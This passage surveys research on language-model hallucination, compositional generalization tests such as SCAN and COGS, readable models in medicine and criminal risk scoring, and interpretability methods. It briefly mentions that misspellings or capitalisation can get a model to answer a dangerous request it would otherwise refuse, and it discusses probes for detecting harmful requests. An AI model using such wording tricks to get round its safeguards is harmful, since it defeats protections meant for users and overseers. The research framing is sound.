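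As Kalai and colleagues observe, language models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because training text names it again and again. Their errors are concentrated on facts that text seldom mentions, such as a stranger's birthday. Lack of contact with the world does not explain this difference, because a text-only model has no more contact with Paris than with the stranger. Sight and touch would not help much with the rarely mentioned facts, since a person cannot tell a stranger's birthday by looking and says "I don't know" when asked.

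Models also make mistakes about form itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the text contained everything needed for the answer. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

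Models that also process images allow a more direct test of whether grounding prevents hallucination. In 2018 Anna Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning programs described objects missing from the picture, and that the programs that did so most tended to make errors driven by which words usually appear together. Yifan Li and colleagues (2023) asked five newer models whether particular objects were in a photograph, and half of those objects were absent. The most accurate model, InstructBLIP, wrongly said yes for about 18% of absent objects chosen at random, and for about 51% of absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

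A model that reports a chair because the image contains a table is using a shortcut, much like the program that recognized boats by the water. Later models do better on this test, so the rates are out of date, but they show that a model with access to images can still report what is usually true instead of what is there. Similarly, Whisper receives the audio and still writes sentences that nobody spoke.

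A defender of the grounding explanation can reply that captioned photographs provide only limited contact with the world. Bender and Koller stress that children learn words by attending to things together with other people, and mention Dutch children who watched German television without learning German. The reply may be right, but the grounding explanation cannot be tested until someone specifies how much contact, and what kind, would be enough.

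Bender and Koller were right that predicting text gives a model no direct information about the world. *Innovation* (2026) makes a related point about an earlier version of Kalai's theory, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source documents might contain. A base model learns what people are likely to write, and a plausible falsehood can be as likely as the truth. But the remedies that have worked so far did not require new information about the world. The four models that checked their own answers made fewer errors with the same knowledge, and the models in PhantomBench often recognized that a concept did not exist when asked.

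## Combining known parts in new ways

The meaning of a sentence depends on both its words and their arrangement, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" mean different things. Speakers often have to understand arrangements that nobody has used before. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization. From the 1980s on, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued that neural networks lacked it. Older methods usually shared the faults that critics found in neural networks, but rule-based systems were better at handling new combinations.

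### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted knowing a language with memorizing an enormous phrase book. A traveler could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers never have such gaps.

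A symbolic system, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, cannot handle "John loves the girl" without also handling "the girl loves John". If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a rule that allows noun phrase + verb + noun phrase produces both sentences, along with "John loves John". Neural networks of the time did not link the sentences in this way. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed representing each person together with a role, so "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" were separate features. Nothing connected them, so a network could learn one sentence and not the other.

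Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic. A designer could, for example, give it a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever it had one for "John loves the girl". They objected that nothing in the design of networks required this, whereas human minds always seem to work this way. Their argument was about how the mind is built, so a network that performs well does not refute it. Good performance shows that a network can be systematic, but not that it must be.

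### Odd past tenses and a failure to copy

A more concrete dispute was over how children learn the past tense of English verbs. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, by Rumelhart and McClelland, presented a network that produced the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs, as an alternative to the view that children learn a rule. Pinker and Prince, a psychologist and a linguist, answered in 1988 that the network sometimes produced forms no child would, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "squakt" for "squatted". A speaker who knows the rule "add -ed" can apply it to a verb that sounds like no other. The network only linked sound patterns to other sound patterns, so it could turn an unfamiliar verb into a blend. Pinker and Prince concluded that people do not learn the past tense this way, though they did not claim that no network could learn it.

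Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, reduced the problem to copying. He trained networks to repeat five-digit binary numbers, but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given the odd number 11111, the networks typically output 11110, whereas people answered 11111 in Marcus's informal tests.

The cause lies in how training adjusts a weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

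The correct last output digit was 0 in every training example, so every correction pushed that digit's output unit toward staying off. The last input digit was also always 0, so its unit had zero activity. The formula therefore gives a change of zero for the weights leading out of that unit, and they kept their random starting values. The other four output units learned to copy, but their corrections did not teach the fifth to do the same. Marcus noted that a computer's copy instruction avoids this problem because it works on any string of digits, including one with a 1 in a position that had always held a 0.

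The demonstration was sound for the networks most popular with psychologists at the time, but it depended on giving each digit its own unit. Marcus acknowledged that what counts as unfamiliar depends on how the input is represented. A network that received the whole number as a single quantity could learn to pass it on unchanged, whether it was odd or even. Networks can also get around the problem by using the same weights at every position, as AlexNet did for images and transformers do for text. Marcus suggested that a network built to manipulate symbols might avoid the limitation too.

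### SCAN

Twenty years later, networks were translating sentences they had never seen, which seemed to settle the matter. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test to check. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network must turn each command into a sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the right answer is

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

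"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. Anyone who has worked out these rules can carry out all 20,910 commands.

The researchers tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, dividing the commands in four different ways. The table gives the accuracy of the best network for each division, averaged over five training runs.

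| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", seen only on its own in training | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", seen only on its own in training | 1.2% |

The random test was easy because the training commands contained nearly every part of each test command. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. In the "jump" test, the networks had learned "run twice", "walk twice" and "jump" by itself, but they almost never got "jump twice" right.

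The difference between "turn left" and "jump" has much the same cause as the failure to copy odd numbers. Many other commands, such as "walk left", include a left turn, so the networks were trained to produce it in many different sequences. They were trained to produce the action JUMP only on its own. Inside one network, the numbers representing "run" were close to those for "look" and "walk", while those for "jump" were not close to any others.

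Accuracy rose gradually as networks trained on more combinations with "jump". The best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after training on eight, and 88.4% after training on 32. One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni also ran a small translation test, in which they taught an English–French network the invented adjective "daxy" by repeating "I am daxy" 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated one of eight simple sentences containing the word, such as "you are daxy". It correctly translated all eight with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

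Baroni then co-wrote *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to his own paper. It argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, since simple modeling tricks can do well on it. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up co-written by Lake and Baroni, tested combinations such as "jump around right", whose words the networks had already seen in other combinations. It found considerable generalization but also failures. Convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet, did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

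### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to real language. A network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event whose agent is x₁. The training sentences have deliberate gaps. "Hedgehog", for example, appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog".

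Transformers and recurrent networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of those that filled the gaps. Their successes on the latter came mostly from familiar words in new roles. They scored close to zero on new structures. They had learned "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, but could not handle "The cake on the table burned", where a similar phrase is the subject. A transformer five times as large did no better. Showing each new word in 100 sentences instead of one helped considerably with new roles but could not help with new structures.

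Kim and Linzen note that rule-based programs for this task generalize to new combinations by design. A translation program with a rule that puts color adjectives after French nouns can apply it to any noun once a linguist adds that noun to the dictionary. The comparison somewhat favors rule-based programs, because a small grammar generated all the COGS sentences, and a program with that grammar would score 100%, but ordinary language contains many sentences that no one has written a rule for.

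*ReCOGS* (2023) found that COGS scores also depended strongly on details of the formulas' format that don't affect their meaning. COGS numbers its variables by the positions of words in the sentence, so a network that has seen long phrases only near the end of a sentence has to deal with unfamiliar numbers as well as an unfamiliar structure when one appears earlier. Changing such details greatly improved the scores of the same kinds of network on new structures. Some of the apparent failure to combine meanings was therefore due to the awkward notation.

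### Splitting the problem, and practice at recombining

Large language models did much better once researchers had them work in steps. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 a few worked examples of SCAN. These showed how to break "jump around left twice" into "jump left", "jump around left" and the full command. The model then translated the shortest piece and used each answer to build the next. It got 99.7% right on the longest commands, where the best recurrent network had scored 20.8%. The same model got about 16% when the worked examples did not split up the commands. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues (2022) scored about 99% on COGS with a similar method.

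People had worked out how to divide the commands for these prompts, which is much of the difficulty in SCAN. The results show that the model could apply rules reliably to short pieces and combine the outputs, but not that it would have found the pieces by itself.

Lake and Baroni took a different approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Their transformer was tiny by the standards of language models. Each practice problem used a new invented language, in which "dax" might stand for a colored circle and another word might mean "three times". The network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. People given the same kind of problem followed the rules about 80% of the time. The network did about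 as well and made some of the same mistakes.

For SCAN, each practice problem changed the meanings of the words, so "walk" might mean JUMP in one problem and LOOK in the next, and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples. It also practiced producing JUMP in every sort of combination, which the networks of 2017 had never done. Its error rate on combinations with "jump" fell below 1%. The method taught only the kind of recombination that the network practiced. The network was wrong every time on commands that needed longer sequences than it had practiced and on the new sentence structures in COGS.

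### Red cubes and blue cubes

Early image generators often drew the right objects and colors but paired them wrongly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its DALL-E 2 struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". DALL-E 2 worked from the list of numbers that CLIP assigns to a whole picture, and OpenAI suspected that this list did not record which color belonged to which object. CLIP's training rarely required it to record the pairing, because it could usually pick the right caption out of thousands of unrelated ones just by detecting that a picture contained cubes, red and blue.

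Later generators do much better. GenEval, an automatic test by Dhruba Ghosh and colleagues (2023), includes prompts that ask for two objects in two different colors. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open generator, got 6% of these right, and the best model in the original study got 35%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 61% in 2025. The test uses other neural networks to find the objects and judge their colors, and these also make mistakes, so the true figures may differ somewhat. Prompts with many attributes or rare combinations remained harder.

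### How large the remaining gap is

Griffiths and colleagues reviewed such results in 2025 and concluded that the gap between networks and people in compositional ability is "smaller than ever before". Lake, whose own test had shown the gap most clearly, is one of the five authors. The review's examples include a language model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to appear in its training text. About two-thirds of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

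They also argue that critics held networks to a standard people do not meet. People use rules of thumb, and their beliefs distort their logical reasoning. A network trained on human-like answers can therefore describe human behavior better than a purely symbolic model, which never makes such mistakes. But they acknowledge that misspellings or capital letters can still lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. A system that applied one rule to every wording of the request would refuse them all.

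Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that tests such as SCAN measure only a model's answers, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with internal representations. A model can give systematic answers by memorizing or by using tricks specific to the task. It can also fail despite having well-organized representations, if another part of the model does not use them.

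Evidence about what happens inside transformers is mixed. Vegner and colleagues cite work on "binding vectors", patterns of numbers that large models use to track which attribute belongs to which person or thing. They also cite a transformer that learned to give directions in Manhattan from records of taxi journeys. It predicted turns extremely well, but its internal map included streets that do not exist, and when researchers forced it to detour, it often failed to find a valid route. In another experiment, researchers could read the right building blocks from a network's internal numbers, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar combinations.

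An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure internal structure directly. If Φ(e) is the list of numbers that a network assigns to expression e, then in a systematic network some fixed operation ⋆ should combine the lists for two parts into the list for the whole:

Φ(jump twice) ≈ Φ(jump) ⋆ Φ(twice).

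The average difference between the two sides is the network's homomorphism error. An and Du trained small transformers on commands with varying amounts of meaningless words added, and this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the networks to keep the error low also raised their accuracy. The measure is rough because it represents a whole expression by the average of the numbers for its words. Nobody has shown that it works for large models.

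Tests of large models also give reason for caution. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, had language models turn questions into database queries. A model that can handle "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" knows all the parts of a question that combines them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores fell from 0.45 to 0.26 to 0.09 as the test questions grew more complex relative to the examples. Even when the prompt supplied all the parts, no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest set. As with COGS, answers must be in an exact notation, so trouble with combining parts is not the only cause of the low scores.

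### The dispute over puzzles and altered arithmetic

The best-known recent argument began in October 2024, when Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school arithmetic problems with changed names and numbers. Some versions included an irrelevant remark. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by about 65% for the worst affected and 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

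Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the smaller drops, from changing only names and numbers, were within the range expected by chance, and that some of the new numbers made the sums harder. This is a good objection to part of the paper, but chance cannot explain the errors on the kiwi problem. The models had probably learned to use every number in a school problem, a shortcut like the one that misled question-answering systems when Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence.

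In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues followed with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long chains of reasoning. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models did well with few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle.

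Alex Lawsen, writing with Anthropic's Claude, answered within days that the models had been marked as failing some tasks that were impossible. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and a solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would exceed that even at two tokens per move. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, the models wrote one. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the point about the river puzzle was correct.

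Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the tests, and the results showed that each side was right about one of the puzzles. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of people when they were given only solvable versions. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though the solution needs only 255 moves and fits easily within the limit.

The models could state the procedure and write a program for it, but could not carry it out hundreds of times without a mistake. People, similarly, cannot follow very long or complicated sentences although they know the grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits of memory and attention, and pointed out that people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. If these limits excuse people's mistakes, they should also excuse a model's mistake on the two-hundredth move, but not its subtraction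 of small kiwis, because that problem takes very little memory.

The models in this dispute are now old. Newer ones score much higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out rules from colored grids and applies them to new grids, and AI systems have also proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. SCAN and COGS are no longer much use for judging such models, because both tests have been public for years and a model may have trained on the answers. More broadly, Vegner and colleagues argue that nobody can be sure a combination is new to a model without knowing what it was trained on. They think claims of full systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

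### Where the success came from

Those smaller models still fail much as they did in 2017, so replacing recurrent networks with transformers was not enough to fix the problem. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) trained a small transformer on SCAN after converting the commands into templates with empty slots, such as "_ around _ twice". Even with this help, the model got only 47.8% of the "jump" combinations right, and about 20% of those with "around right".

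Size by itself does not explain the change either. The fivefold larger transformer did no better on COGS, and code-davinci-002 needed the right prompt to solve SCAN, while Lake and Baroni's tiny network learned to use "jump" correctly. More training text probably helped by showing models each word in more contexts. In SCAN, accuracy rose as the network saw "jump" in more combinations, and the translation network had no trouble with "tired". Trillions of words of text include nearly every common word in thousands of settings, so a model trained on them seldom faces a gap as wide as the ones these tests created. This fits the finding that image generators have more trouble with rare combinations.

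Griffiths and colleagues emphasize the training data. A network trained on text and code learns from the products of symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages. This is plausible, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of code. In Zhou's experiment, code-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-002, which scored 76% with the same method. But OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, so both had trained on code.

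The evidence is strongest for writing out steps, because the same model went from about 16% to 99.7% when the worked examples showed it how to split the command. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning without being shown how. Writing out steps turns one long, unfamiliar problem into several short, familiar ones. It also gives the model something close to what Marcus said networks needed, since the model writes an intermediate result in symbols, reads it back and applies the next operation to it.

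Marcus and other defenders of symbols were therefore partly right. The networks of their time did not extend rules to new cases, and the fixes do involve symbols. But engineers did not have to build rules or variables into the network, which these critics had generally recommended. Kim and Linzen had likewise suggested that the hardest parts of COGS might require networks built around the tree structure of sentences, but an ordinary language model with a good prompt managed without them. Griffiths and colleagues go further and argue that the success of networks undermines the case that the human mind uses symbols, the claim Fodor and Pylyshyn most wanted to establish.

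Their point about guarantees still holds. A rule-based program that can carry out "walk twice" and "jump" will carry out "jump twice", and anyone can confirm this by reading its rules. A developer can test a language model on thousands of combinations and still not be certain it will handle the next one.

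## The demand for models that can be explained

Readable rules also let people spot the ones that would do harm. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one set of records, researchers compared pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient. The researchers still judged the network too risky to use and chose logistic regression.

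Their reason came from another program in the project, which learned readable rules from the records. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A program that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that was saving them. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the rule made those predictions more accurate.

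The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

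### Repairing the model

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records with an additive model, which calculates

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. The model has 46 such terms, one for each fact about the patient, and ten more for pairs of facts. A doctor can view every term as a graph. The function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability, so a baseline of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and a term that adds 1 point raises that risk to about 23%.

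The graph for asthma showed that having it lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw its graph without changing the others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, states that the old network had probably learned such patterns as well. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

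The table shows how often each method gave the higher risk to the right patient. The second task was to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees and are hard to read.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Additive model | 85.4% | 78.0% |
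| Additive model with pairs | 85.8% | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| LogitBoost | 84.9% | 78.4% |

The additive model roughly matched the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 2 points on these pneumonia records. The additive model lost about a point when Caruana and colleagues made it use hand-built features instead of learning its own curves. Medical experts had created those features in the 1990s by dividing ages and test results into ranges that made clinical sense.

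### The case for readable models

The vision researchers who complained of losing to a "big black box" expected to justify every step of a program. Koehn doubted that developers could trace a neural translator's errors to their causes. The pneumonia study shows that someone who can read a model can find a fault that testing misses because the test data share it, and can repair it without disturbing the rest of the model. High accuracy is no substitute for being able to read the model, since the asthma rule and the X-ray networks that recognized hospitals both did well on familiar data.

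Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who develops readable models, turned this into a general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which.

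An imitation can also reach the same answers for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Their formula used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through facts that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history.

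Rudin's alternative is a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimizes

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

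COMPAS is an odd example to use against machine learning, because experts designed it by hand. It is a black box only because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin thinks people could understand the formula if they saw it. The comparison is a good argument for short, public formulas, but it provides little evidence about neural networks.

Rudin also calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less readable. She has good evidence for records made up of meaningful facts such as age, including the pneumonia results. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of method changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more. But she acknowledges that neural networks have a large advantage in computer vision. She thinks developers can build some readability into those networks without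 losing accuracy, which is different from going back to hand-built features.

### Whether anyone could read the older systems

A phrase-based translator could have millions of entries in its table, and a vision system could describe one picture with many thousands of measurements. Whether people could understand such systems depends on what "understand" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

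A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Rudin's three rules pass this test, but the translator and the vision system do not. Caruana's additive model for predicting hospital readmissions has 4,456 terms, and his team examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Lipton points out that a small neural network can be more transparent in this sense than a long list of rules.

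A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning that people can grasp. Phrase tables do well by this standard because anyone who knows both languages can read an entry and delete a bad one. In vision systems, Szegedy and colleagues note, a single hand-built feature, such as a histogram of colors, is often easy to interpret. But the classifier's weights applied to condensed statistics of many such features, and one of those weights means little to a person. Neural networks start from pixels or words, whereas linear models, Lipton observes, often need heavily engineered features to compete with them and so lose their decomposability.

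Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, but there is no such proof for deep networks. This is an advantage of the older classifiers, though it would not have helped anyone find the asthma rule.

The classifier that relied on a tag in the horse pictures suggests that readable parts helped little in vision. Experts understood its components well, but Lapuschkin and colleagues still had to examine it from outside, as they did with the neural network, to learn what it relied on. The feature engineers could explain how they had built their systems, but often not why a system gave a particular answer. The objection is much stronger for translation, where a developer could trace an error to a phrase and correct it.

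### Reasons that a person can contest

People who ask for explanations want different things. A defendant or loan applicant wants a reason they can contest, a developer wants to find faults, and a hospital or regulator may want a guarantee that certain faults are absent. A method that meets one of these demands may not meet the others.

Lipton discusses European rules that would give people the right to have automated decisions explained and to contest them. He argues that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes claims they could show to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they do. Rudin's rules meet the first condition, because a defendant can object that one of the four prior offenses belongs to somebody else.

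A bank could instead tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had had $1,000 less debt. This gives her something to check without revealing the model. Rudin finds such statements inadequate for serious decisions, partly because they do not show how to weigh facts that are missing from the database. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually cruel needs to know whether the risk score already reflects this. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

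A drawback of openness is that people can manipulate a score they understand. Lipton notes that borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which does not make them any better at repaying. Rudin answers that a score that can be manipulated this way was probably badly designed. This is a fair reply for credit scores, but it sets a standard that is hard for designers to meet, since few measures hold up when people try to exploit them.

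Human decision-makers do not meet a strict standard of explanation either. Lipton observes that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Admissions officers have used words such as "leadership" to disguise discrimination, and a program that learns to give pleasing reasons could do the same.

### Units, directions and superposition

Researchers who wanted to find faults in neural networks began with single units. They collected the pictures that made a unit respond most strongly and looked for what the pictures had in common. In the paper that reported adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues tried the same thing with random mixtures of units. They searched for the pictures x that maximized

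v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x),

where φ₁(x) to φₙ(x) are the outputs of a layer's units and v₁ to vₙ are random weights. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible outputs. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Judging by eye, on a digit network and AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures a random direction selected had as much in common as those a single unit selected. One random direction, for example, picked out handwritten digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the information in the upper layers lies in the whole space of outputs instead of in individual units, which was a problem for anyone hoping to interpret a network unit by unit.

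The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and must record three features: cats, cars and clocks. It can assign them three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), clock = (−0.5, −0.87).

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's output by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting a negative total to zero. The table shows the resulting values.

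| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present but fails when all three are, so it suits features that rarely occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because an output of −0.5 from unit 1 could mean a car or a clock.

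A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the hidden directions. It turns the list of outputs x into a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, none of them negative, and then rebuilds x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction of length 1 that the autoencoder learns. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. In the example, an autoencoder could represent a car with one direction for each unit, at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37. If the car has its own direction, the total is only 1, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder toward the three real features. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

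### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study this. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a version for GPT-2. This version replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a part's output from its input using a few active features. For a single prompt, researchers can then calculate how strongly each active feature affected later ones and draw the main influences as a graph. They can test the graph by changing a feature and seeing how the answer changes.

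In the best-known example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the second line, so the model had picked a rhyme in advance. Critics had said this kind of explanation was missing. But each graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

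### Explanations that failed their tests

A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. A map can look persuasive even if it barely differs from the map for a wrong answer. In an example from Rudin, a picture of a dog has nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute." In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The network could no longer recognize anything, yet some methods still drew much the same maps. These methods were largely tracing the edges in the picture, which don't depend on what the network has learned. Other methods passed the test. A map is therefore best used to suggest an experiment, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture to see whether the score would fall.

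Sparse autoencoders also had problems. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) considered what happens when a researcher replaces a language model's internal activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Bushnaq roughly estimated that the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The reconstructions evidently left out much of the information the model used.

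In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempts to detect harmful requests from a language model's internal numbers. A linear probe trained on labeled examples did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. This undermined the hope that autoencoders had found the model's natural units. They may still be useful for discovering unknown problems, because a probe can only find what a researcher already has examples of. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

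In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, was hard to interpret. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, Szegedy and colleagues' result may reflect the networks of 2013 more than neural networks in general.

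In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single units in openly available language models and found them easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. The units detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as simple classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### What laboratories use interpretability for

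Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release with a tool that describes a model's internal numbers in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers h into a text z, and the second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimizes the average of

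‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the second copy's attempt. The rebuilt numbers captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

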